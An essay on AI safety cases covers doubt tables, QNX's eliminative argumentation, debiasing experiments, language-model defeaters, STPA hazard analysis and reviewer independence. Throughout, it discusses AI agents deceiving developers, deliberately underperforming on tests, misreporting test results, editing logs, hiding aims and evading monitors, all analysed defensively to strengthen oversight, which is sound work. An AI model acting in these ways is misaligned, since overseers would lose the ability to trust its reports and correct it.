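In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company's use of an AI coding agent and recorded their doubts about it in a table. They found doubts by checking whether the argument was logically valid, reviewing known objections to a safety case they had borrowed, brainstorming as a group, and drafting, since the rules for each step made them state its conditions. The table lists 18 doubts, each with the part of the case it attacks, its status and its severity. One had been superseded and the other 17 were still unresolved in some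 way, which is normal for a draft. The team warned against reading an open doubt as proof that the case would fail. One doubt, rated high in severity, is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agent. According to the table, more evidence or better arguments cannot solve this. An author writing only in support of the system would have had little reason to include that note.

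Listing doubts about a safety case does not force a developer to act on them. DeepMind had published several doubts about its own case, including that the model might have deliberately underperformed on the tests, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of how much risk these doubts implied and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable.

### Seven safety cases for one operating system

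The most concrete evidence that eliminative argumentation finds missed problems comes from BlackBerry QNX, which wrote six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. Auditors accepted all six and certified the product to demanding levels of the international standards for electronic safety systems and, from 2013, for cars. For the 2018 certification, the company kept the usual diagrams but had its engineers argue that the system was unsafe, then try to eliminate each argument. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that this exposed more than twenty problems the company had previously missed.

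Some were procedural and others technical. The company fixed the trivial ones immediately. For those that would take longer, it sent thirteen "concession requests" to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits a problem complying with a particular paragraph of the standard, sets out a plan to fix it and promises regular progress reports.

One problem was in the company's code reviews. Programmers had to run an automatic check on every code change and publish the results when they sent the change for review. In earlier years, the people preparing the safety case had asked whether the programmers followed this process. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews found the same. In 2018 the question became whether anyone could think of a time when the process had not been followed. Some programmers then said they had been worried for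 a while. They always published results with the first version of a change, but not always with versions revised after review.

The company also had to send customers a regular document describing bugs that might affect safety. The engineers deliberately doubted that it was complete, accurate and on time. They could not eliminate the doubt about timing, and when they investigated, they found that the schedule had sometimes slipped. Similarly, they could not show that the faults they injected into the core of the operating system during tests resembled the random errors that occur in real use, so they took steps to make the tests more realistic.

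Hobbs thinks the new questions let people mention minor worries that hadn't seemed serious enough to report. He doesn't think anyone had meant to mislead the auditors in earlier years. The questions also made use of confirmation bias, because engineers trying to prove that evidence is inadequate will look hard for inadequacies. Most of the possible problems they raised turned out not to be real, so the company spent time on false alarms. Hobbs reports that the total work still fell, because the company no longer needed to write a second safety case in another notation to convince its own engineers.

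The account gives a plausible mechanism, and the company sent its certifier thirteen admissions, which a firm that wanted an easy certification would not have done. But the account is weak evidence that eliminative argumentation works better than an ordinary safety case. Hobbs was using the method at his own company and already believed that the usual notation encouraged bias. He had no comparison group, such as a second team writing an ordinary case for the same product in the same year. He doesn't report how many problems the six earlier cases had exposed, how serious the twenty were, or how many the new method also missed. The engineers in 2018 knew they were trying something new and may simply have worked harder.

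Repetition alone is a poor explanation for the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ordinary review catches 30 per cent of the problems still present. Six reviews would leave about 12 per cent of the original problems. For a seventh ordinary review to find twenty, about 67 must have remained, so the product would have started with more than 550. More likely, the usual questions could not reveal some problems however often people asked them, or some had arisen since 2016.

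Hobbs also says that auditors could have found all of his examples without the new method. In the code review example, the programmers already knew the missing information. A company can draw out that kind of knowledge with little effort by asking staff for exceptions instead of confirmation. But if a model is hiding something, its developers may have no worries to report.

### Experiments on considering the opposite

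Psychologists have tested simpler versions of the same idea in controlled experiments. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students judged studies of the death penalty by whether they agreed with the findings. Telling some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and in that group the bias largely disappeared. A standard that tells authors to be objective will therefore probably not reduce their bias.

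In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer had 60 German car experts estimate the value of a used car after the experimenter mentioned a figure of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts who heard the high figure gave estimates about 1,000 marks higher, on average, than those who heard the low one. When the experimenter asked for reasons why the figure might be wrong before the experts gave their estimates, the gap shrank to about 350 marks. A reviewer who starts from the developer's conclusion is in a similar position, and this result suggests that naming reasons against the conclusion would reduce its influence without removing it.

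The choice of question also matters. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, people read a mock police file, and those who named a suspect early later gave more weight to evidence against that person. Asking them why their suspect might be the wrong one reduced the bias, but asking them to think of other suspects did not. For a safety case, this favours asking "why might this claim be false?" over a general request to consider alternatives.

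A longer list of doubts is not always better. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people in 2002 to list either two or ten ways in which a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it hard, and saw the real outcome as more inevitable. A safety case author who struggles to complete a compulsory list of twenty defeaters might likewise decide there isn't much to doubt. Nobody has tested this on safety cases, but it is a reason not to set a quota.

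These tasks were short, and participants mostly had no financial stake in the topics. An instruction that works for ten minutes in a laboratory may not be effective over months of work on a product that the author's employer wants to sell.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried a more elaborate procedure called "analysis of competing hypotheses", which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seemed to fit. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence consistent with every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst should prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. The procedure is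 close to what Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to do with counterclaims, but its results have been disappointing.

In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues tested the procedure on 24 people, using evidence about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. It reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known answer. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts trained in the procedure did not follow all its steps. Martha Whitesmith also tested it in 2019 and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

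These studies are too small to show that the procedure is useless. With 25 people in each group, an experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and would often miss a smaller one. But agencies taught the procedure for years before anyone tested it properly, and the tests have not shown the benefit the agencies expected. Developers should be wary of assuming that a bigger table of doubts means less bias. Present evidence better supports asking one pointed question at the moment of judgement than using this procedure, which experts find too tedious to finish.

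### Doubts written by machines

Researchers have begun using language models to look for defeaters because the models can produce objections faster than any engineer and have no career stake in the release. Early studies, including *CoDefeater* (2024) and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), were encouraging about the models' ability to produce relevant doubts, but the quality of those doubts is hard to judge.

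Viger and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beam. Each defeater had to cover what the problem was, where in the case it arose and why it mattered. Two safety experts scored each part 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. One defeater for the collider was that the case relied entirely on one system to detect dangerous beam losses. It scored well for what and where but was generic about why. One for the car was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine learning system. The experts thought the reason was sound but that the defeater did not identify which claim it challenged.

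The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, where the experts agreed on 42 out of 75. If they had scored at random, each keeping their own proportions of 0s, 1s and 2s, they would have agreed on about 43.

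Rohlinger and colleagues see this as a reason to automate the scoring. They trained a classifier on the defeaters the experts had agreed about, and it achieved an average F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.84. Automation makes the scoring more consistent, but a classifier trained on experts' ratings can only reproduce their idea of a good doubt. If two specialists disagree about whether a reason is convincing, a consistent answer is not much use until someone finds out which of them was right. The scores also don't measure whether a doubt was new to the engineers or led them to a real fault, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

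Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a caution from Patrick Graydon, the NASA researcher who had tested methods for calculating confidence. He observed that some of this work had redefined defeaters as hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in an argument, and suggested that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. A model trained on thousands of engineering documents can easily write "the sensor may fail" about any system with a sensor. Engineers then have to review a long list of true but familiar points, and may miss one they hadn't considered.

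Models could also help to rank doubts. Barrett and colleagues (2025) had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panel members give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. They used the estimates to assess how likely particular doubts about a cyberattack safety case were to be right. Their scheme for deciding which doubts to tackle first also considers how much damage each would do to the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. They argue that model panels are more reproducible than human ones and potentially more transparent. But a model panel can repeat the same errors, particularly if all its members learned from similar text.

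An AI model asked for reasons to think that another model is deceptive could itself be deceptive and leave out the most important doubt. This is a particular concern if both models come from the same company. The objections it does give can still be useful, because an engineer can check them without trusting the model, but she cannot assume that the list is complete. Barrett and colleagues recommend involving outside people as well, with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning.

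### One non-deception claim

Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent on its own software, and its safety case includes the claim that the agent does not knowingly misreport the results of the software tests it runs to check whether code works. As evidence, engineers compared the agent's reports with the computer's logs in 1,000 randomly chosen work sessions and found no false reports. The agent also reported honestly in twenty staged scenarios where the tests failed and it could have finished sooner by lying. The safety case's author now has to attack this claim in all three ways.

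| Doubt | Kind | What would remove it | Removable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has misreported a test run in a session nobody checked | Rebutting | Automatic comparison of every report with its log | Yes |
| The agent misreports tests that it runs outside the logged system | Rebutting | Blocking test runs outside that system | Yes, if the block holds |
| The agent can edit the logs | Undermining | Storing the logs where it cannot write | Yes |
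| The team threw out failed scenarios after finding excuses for them | Undermining | Fixing the grounds for exclusion in advance and publishing every run | Yes |
| A clean sample of 1,000 sessions is too small | Undercutting | Checking all sessions | Yes |
| The agent recognised the staged scenarios | Undercutting | Evidence that it cannot tell them from real work | No |
| An agent that lies only when the stakes are high would have the same record | Undercutting | Knowledge of how such an agent behaves the rest of the time | No |
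| Honesty about test results does not show honesty about anything else | Undercutting | A way to check the agent's statements about its reasons and aims | No |

A sample of 1,000 sessions without a false report rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for the Nimrod's clean record. A company that runs 100,000 sessions a month could still receive up to 300 false reports in each one. The author can remove this doubt with a program that checks every session, which takes little effort because the logs contain the right answer.

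The same program also lets the company drop the word "knowingly" from its claim. Ordinarily, if a report did not match its log, the company would have to work out whether the agent lied or made a mistake. It could instead claim that the agent's test reports match the logs, which is harder for the agent to satisfy but much easier for a reviewer to check. Developers can often replace a claim about honesty with one about accuracy when the claim is narrow and concerns facts that a computer can record.

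In this example, ordinary engineering can remove doubts about what has already happened, but not doubts about why the agent did what it did or what it would do in situations nobody has recorded. Writing more doubts, or cleverer ones, won't resolve those that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that engineers show that a system meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which they can seldom do for learned behaviour.

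The gap is wider for the broad claim that a model does not mislead its developers about its aims. A rebutting doubt is that the model has a hidden aim. The main evidence against this is an audit that found nothing, but an undercutting doubt is that the audit would have found nothing even if the model had one. The author cannot remove the undercutting doubt by checking more sessions, because no log contains the model's real aims.

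The author can still record a doubt she cannot resolve. She might write that the company cannot rule out an agent that lies rarely and only when it matters, but accepts this risk because people review every change to critical code and the agent has no access to the systems that monitor it. The safety case then rests on the reviews and access limits, which engineers can test, instead of on the agent's honesty. If the company later wants to remove those limits to save money, the record shows which doubt they were meant to address.

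### Objections that are easy to answer

An author who has to supply the objections to her own safety case can choose ones she knows how to answer. She might doubt that the agent's reports are correctly formatted, then show that they are. If she answers nine doubts like this and leaves one serious one unresolved, she scores nine out of ten. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein decline to turn this count into a percentage, which helps a little, but a busy executive will still read it as 90%. The finished document could be more misleading than an ordinary safety case, because it looks as though someone has already tried hard to find its flaws.

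Authors sometimes raise serious doubts about their own safety cases. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case listed 20 doubts about its argument and marked 10 as ones DeepMind had already raised. These included some of the most damaging, such as the possibility of deliberate underperformance and the weakness of comparing the oversight of AI with the oversight of employees. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, DeepMind had little to lose by being candid, as with Anthropic's pilot report.

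Several of the 10 doubts that DeepMind had not raised were about how it had framed the argument. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, not the whole agent with its tools and memory. Nine of its eleven tests of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, were variations on noticing that a configuration file needed changing. An honest author could easily miss such points, because she would have to question choices she made before she started looking for doubts. DeepMind may also have thought of some of these doubts and left them out, but readers can't tell from the published document.

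A required counter-case is harder to fill with trivia than a required list, because ten weak objections can make a respectable list without adding up to an argument that the system is unsafe. *Lessons from External Review* includes three counter-cases, one of which is that the test results cannot establish that the model lacks dangerous abilities. That counter-case combines six separate arguments, any of which would be enough if it succeeded. The reviewers tried to show only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion that Gemini could not cause severe harm, not that Gemini would cause it. This lower bar is sensible for deception, because nobody could write a convincing argument that a particular model is deceptive without observing it deceive.

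An author can still write a weak counter-case to her own safety case, and an assigned devil's advocate may argue without much conviction. So it helps to take some doubts from sources the author does not control. At QNX, programmers supplied them, and they had less need than the author for the safety case to succeed. Doubts could also come from the record of a previous safety case, from incidents with earlier models, or from a language model whose full output goes to the reviewer before the author can edit it. If the same serious doubt appears in three of these sources but not in the author's list, she should explain why it is missing.

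The DeepMind reviewers also recommend that the developer say which parts of its case it considers weakest, and that reviewers ideally make their own judgement before they see the answer. An author who has listed only easy doubts then has to either name one of them as the most serious she could find or admit to something worse. If she names the formatting of the agent's reports and the reviewers name the agent's behaviour when the stakes are high, the reviewers know where to start asking questions.

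## What changes if the analysis starts from hazards?

An author who lists doubts about a safety case has already chosen its main claim, so most of the doubts will be about that claim. Nancy Leveson would have engineers ask how the system could cause harm, and change the design to prevent it, before anyone argues that the system is safe. This should leave an author less room to choose a convenient claim, because the list of harms is written first.

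Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), rests on her theory of accidents, STAMP. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which is about AI tools for safety analysis, the theory's central insight is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. Investigators concluded that its software had probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs moved normally and the software followed its instructions, but the designers had not allowed for that jolt.

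### The four steps

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of analysis, illustrated here with an invented example. A water company lets an AI agent maintain the alarm software at a treatment works. The agent proposes changes and writes a report on each one, and a human operator approves or rejects them. The agent reports that one change only removes duplicate alarms, but the change also switches off the alarm for too much chlorine. The operator approves it.

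The analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept, such as customers falling ill. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it. "The works is running without a chlorine alarm" is a hazard, even though people will be hurt only if the dosing also goes wrong. Each hazard implies a design constraint, which in this case is that the works must never run without a chlorine alarm. The analysts do not list "the agent is deceptive" as a hazard, because deception is only one possible cause of the works running without an alarm.

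Next they draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. A manager sets the rules for approvals. The operator approves, rejects or reverses changes, the agent edits the software, and the software raises alarms about the water. The operator receives the agent's reports and the alarms. The drawing shows that the operator's only account of a change comes from the agent that made it.

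In the third step, the analysts check each instruction in the drawing for unsafe control actions, meaning ways it could lead to a hazard. Someone might not give the instruction, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. For example, the operator might fail to approve the repair of a faulty alarm, approve a change that switches off a good one, or approve a change before its trial on a spare system has finished. The approval might also stay valid after the agent has revised the change.

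Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. Here they would ask why a competent operator would approve a change that switches off the chlorine alarm.

### Questions that a non-deception claim skips

Deception is one answer, but there are several others.

| Why the operator might approve the change | Would proof that the agent never deceives rule it out? | Possible safeguard |
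|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the alarm will stop and reports otherwise | Yes | A separate program lists every alarm setting that would change |
| The agent misreads its own test results | No | The same list, shown beside the original results |
| Every test passed, but none covered the chlorine alarm | No | A compulsory test for each safety alarm |
| The operator reads the agent's explanation first and looks only for what it describes | No | The list of changed settings comes before the explanation |
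| The operator has 60 approvals to finish before the end of the shift | No | A limit on approvals per shift |
| An automatic monitor flags the change after it has gone live | No | The change waits for the monitor's result |

A developer could show that the agent is not deceptive and still leave five of these six routes open. The separate program helps with the first two, whether the false report was a lie or a mistake.

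The best safeguard may be a second chlorine alarm, wired directly to its own sensor and outside the software the agent can edit. It isn't in the table, but it would protect customers in all six cases. An author defending the agent's honesty would have little reason to suggest it, because it wouldn't make the agent more honest.

As an invented example, suppose the operator approves 1,000 changes a year. Honest mistakes make the agent's report dangerously misleading in one change in 200, and deception does so in one in 10,000. That averages five such reports a year from mistakes and one every ten years from deception. Proof that the agent never deceives would still leave the five from mistakes. A separate list of changed settings that exposed nine in ten of the mistakes, but no deceptions, would leave only one such report every two years from mistakes and one every ten years from deception.

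On these numbers, the proof would be worth more than the list only if a deceptive report did over 45 times as much harm as a mistaken one. That is unlikely at a single waterworks. It is much more plausible for a model that helps to run its developer's research and security, since such a model could choose when to act and what to target. So this argument for looking beyond deception is stronger for ordinary uses than for the catastrophic cases that worry AI developers most.

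### Comparison with older methods

The main older methods look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each component, list the ways it could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Either should find a dead chlorine sensor or a stuck dosing pump. A good engineer could add "operator believes a false report" to a fault tree, but the method would not prompt her to.

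There is some evidence that STPA finds more than the other two methods. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply all three to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but those with little experience took longer with it. Leveson and her colleagues also cite a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, on a nuclear plant design that had already been involved in an accident. The analysts had not been told about the accident, and only those using STPA found the sequence of events that led to it.

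In 2017, however, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. The three studies are small, and none counted how many accidents the extra findings prevented. In the experiment with students, the longer list may be partly due to the extra time they spent on it.

Mylius reports that Google used STPA on its own software. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google concluded that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This shows that the method need not take much staff time. But Google made that judgment with hindsight, and it did not have a second pair of engineers spend five months on the same software using another method.

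### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Mylius found in 2025 that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. He applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside the company that built it. He took the setting from a published sketch of a safety case, which argued that safeguards would prevent harm even if the agent was trying to cause it. He listed at least 24 control actions, so checking each against the four standard possibilities means answering at least 96 questions before anyone looks for causes.

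One unsafe action on Mylius's list is that the safeguards team delays shutting the agent down after detecting an attempt to leak sensitive code. He attributes the delay to pressure on staff to finish valuable research and to the security team's lack of authority to insist. Testing the model would not find this problem, because the model does not make the decision. Mylius says the sketch was never meant to be complete, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found what he added.

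He also shows how to build a safety case from the results. The top claim is still that the system is safe to deploy, but the claims below it come from the analysis, so the safety case's author has less freedom to choose them. The developer argues that it prevents each loss by preventing the hazards that lead to it, and prevents each hazard by dealing with every unsafe control action and the scenarios behind it. If the developer later gives the agent new permissions, its engineers can trace which parts of the argument have changed.

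Other researchers have applied STPA to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably oversee or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that conditions around a control loop can cause a loss even when every component in the loop works properly. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI company whose coding agents change its internal software. They based the company on public documents and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restricted access.

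One unsafe control action they identify is a stop order that reaches an agent after it has done damage. In one scenario the order is late because the approval procedure is slow, and in another because the warning waits in a queue. They also looked for gaps in the developers' published frameworks. The frameworks give someone authority to expand the use of a model before its audit is finished, but name nobody with authority to reduce that use. They add that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents.

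Carlucci and colleagues added FRAM, a method for finding problems that arise from ordinary work even when every control functions as intended. In one result, similar to the waterworks example, a coding agent submits its change with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. They think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe monitoring that runs after the agent's session ends, so the monitor's verdict may also reach the reviewer too late.

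Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a developer, so they could not check whether any of this happens in practice. They reported discarding some of their initial patterns, including one that turned out to be unrealistic with the assumed safeguards in place. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because they thought rankings would look more precise than public information allows.

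### Arguing for safety after the fact

If a company does this analysis only when the model is finished, it is too late to change most of the design. Feakins and colleagues make this complaint about AI safety cases generally. They note that Clymer and colleagues tie their safety cases to a "deployment window" and focus on release decisions, while saying that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI do discuss development but propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another.

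They want developers to consider hazards when they choose training data, training methods and the basic design of the model. For example, some designs would let a model reason in a form that people cannot read. Managers could weigh that danger before building such a model, whereas a team writing a safety case at release could only report that it cannot read the reasoning. A developer that listed deception as a hazard from the start would also have a reason to check during training whether it was grading the model's written reasoning, while it could still stop doing so.

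OpenAI's stated aim of writing safety cases for training runs partly answers this criticism. But developers commit money and staff to training runs too, so a team arguing that a run is safe may be as reluctant to stop it as a later team is to delay a release.

In their case study, Feakins and colleagues start with the top-level goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this goal by examining hazardous events, with two as examples. One is that the model has dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training but pursues different ones. They argue that each event is controlled during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cite published research as evidence for each part.

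When the analysis starts from hazards, a developer can't deal with deception by pointing to a single round of tests before release. It would have to explain what it did in training to make deception less likely, what limits the damage if the model is deceptive anyway, and how it would notice deception after release. Engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Nobody can yet measure the likelihood of deception well, so the second step may often have to rely on reducing severity, for example by restricting the model's access.

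The case study does not try to solve the problem of evidence. Feakins and colleagues say the definition of deceptive alignment is less certain than that of their other hazard. They also ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. Leveson's definitions suggest another difficulty, because deceptive alignment describes the inside of one component, whereas a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system, such as "people are relying on false information about what the model has done". A hazard defined this way is easier to design against, because people can rely less on the model, or check what it tells them, without knowing its aims.

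### The risk case

In his 2009 review of the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave proposed a similar change to the starting point of safety cases. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence rename them "Risk Cases", to emphasise that "they are about managing risk, not assuming safety". Each aircraft type would have a single concise risk case, which the regulator or the armed forces would write and keep up to date throughout its life. Haddon-Cave summed up his principles as SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

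He drew on John McDermid and Tim Kelly, the York safety specialists, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". It should also show where someone still needs to act. By that standard, the Nimrod's open hazards belonged at the front of its safety case.

The government rejected Haddon-Cave's new name for safety cases but accepted much of the substance. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reproduces the government's replies. The defence secretary said that "safety case" was widely used and well understood, that a new name would add confusion, and that "the intent will be achieved without the name change". He agreed in principle to keep safety cases slimmer and to have the Ministry take charge of compiling them, although manufacturers would still provide the initial case for a new design.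 For aircraft, he accepted Haddon-Cave's proposed definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the response, including the new approach to safety cases, in a statement headed *Nimrod Review*.

It is hard to tell whether the government achieved the intent. The audit panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become slimmer. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* makes operators responsible for identifying and managing the risks of their own activity, which is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted. Yet the authority's definition of a safety case that SCSC criticised in 2021 was still a structured argument that an air system is safe, more than a decade after Haddon-Cave tried to remove the favourable conclusion.

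The term "risk case" has since been used in writing about AI with a different meaning. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, and the International AI Safety Report later cited the suggestion. Their risk case resembles the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, whereas Haddon-Cave wanted the risk case to replace the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object to this use of the term and say that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. The government's replies support only the narrower claim that it rejected the name. Nothing in them suggests that a second document arguing against the first would fail.

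Renaming a document probably wouldn't change much by itself. In the death penalty experiments, telling people to be unbiased did not make them less biased, and a new title is a weaker instruction than that. Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports but still uses them to argue for safety.

### Where hazard analysis falls short

The same people may write both the hazard list and the safety case. In the insulin pump example, Hawkins builds the argument around three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. If the author had left out electric shock, the safety case would cover those three thoroughly and omit it. The strategy covers "identified credible hazards", so someone has to decide which hazards are credible. Hawkins requires authors to stop and look for challenges after each layer of the argument, which should help, but the author may think the missing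 hazard is too far-fetched to raise.

Even a complete list of hazards may not help. The Nimrod's list included the fire that probably destroyed XV230, and Boeing had analysed an unwanted activation of MCAS, yet people neglected or misjudged both hazards. STPA would have prompted Boeing to question its assumption about the pilots, but an engineer who believed they would cope could still have recorded that belief as the answer.

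Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different hazard lists from the same sources. They consider this normal for such methods, which make analysts' judgements visible without removing them. A company can use the variation to estimate how many hazards it has missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, a second team working separately lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all the hazards, there are about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that each team's omissions are independent of the other's. If both teams believe that the model is honest, they will overlook the same hazards, their lists will agree more closely, and the estimate will be too low.

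Analysts increasingly use language models for hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues, who used one themselves, warn that its help can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it lists include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. The second could happen in any office, but the first is more serious if the system under analysis can write to its own documentation, as a coding agent often can.

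STPA also can't measure whether a model deceives. Analysts can put "the agent knowingly misreports its work" into a scenario and work out which safeguards would contain it, but they don't learn how likely it is. Often they can assume the worst instead and see whether the safeguards hold. That works for a chlorine alarm, where a separate sensor is cheap. It is much harder for an agent whose work is useful because no person could check it all. Whoever decides how much of that work to leave unchecked needs some estimate of how trustworthy the agent is.

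Some methods don't cover deliberate deception. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if an agent adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring, so their findings about tired or trusting reviewers hold only for agents that aren't trying to exploit those reviewers.

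Leveson's preference for detailed rules based on past accidents is even harder to apply to AI. The Hartley Colliery disaster led Parliament to require a second way out of coal mines, but Carlucci and colleagues put the number of catastrophic losses of control to AI at zero, so rule-writers have no such accident to work from. Hazard analysis partly fills the gap because engineers can do it before the first accident, but without accidents they can't learn which of their scenarios matter.

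A regulator could start by basing rules on smaller incidents. It could, for example, require every developer to use the kind of monitor that OpenAI added after its model got past a security scanner. But such rules would cover only the deceptions that somebody noticed.

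## Can an independent team correct a developer's case?

Two teams that both believe a model is honest will tend to miss the same hazards, so a developer gains little by having like-minded colleagues check each other's work. The usual remedy is a challenge team from outside the group that wrote the safety case, whose task is to find flaws in the case. Outside reviewers have found errors in AI developers' arguments and holes in their safeguards. But developers choose the reviewers and largely decide what the reviewers can see and publish.

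### What makes a reviewer independent

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, yet it signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports. So it isn't enough for reviewers to work for a different company; it also matters who pays them, who decides what they examine, what they can access, whether they can publish what they find, and whether they can stop a release.

A reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others. METR (2026) took no payment for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. METR had ten business days of access to the model and did not try to assess its alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match its developer's. A reader who knew only that an independent evaluator had tested the model might wrongly assume that someone outside Anthropic had checked it for deception.

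Reviewers who take no money from a developer may still depend on it for access, which it can refuse next time. Access matters more now because testing a finished model leaves so much out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release, such as by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and outsiders can't test those by only chatting with the model. But companies want confidentiality agreements from anyone who sees their training data, which most restricts what the best-informed reviewers can say.

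### How older industries grade independence

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has three grades of independence for assessors. An independent person had no direct responsibility for the work. An independent department is separate from the departments that did it. An independent organisation has its own management and resources.

The grade of independence a company needs depends on how reliable the system must be. If a continuously operating safety function is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, an independent person can assess it. If the limit is once in 100 million hours, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. Between these limits the company has some choice, but the standard pushes it towards the higher grade when the design is new or complex, or when the company has little experience with similar designs. By that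 reasoning, a frontier AI model would need the highest grade.

For the most critical airborne software, DO-178C requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives, which means that someone other than the person who produced an item has to check it. The car industry's ISO 26262 allows the assessor of the most critical systems to work for the same company as the designers, but the two must have separate management, resources and authority to release the product. This separation helps because an assessor whose boss wants to ship the product isn't in a strong position to object.

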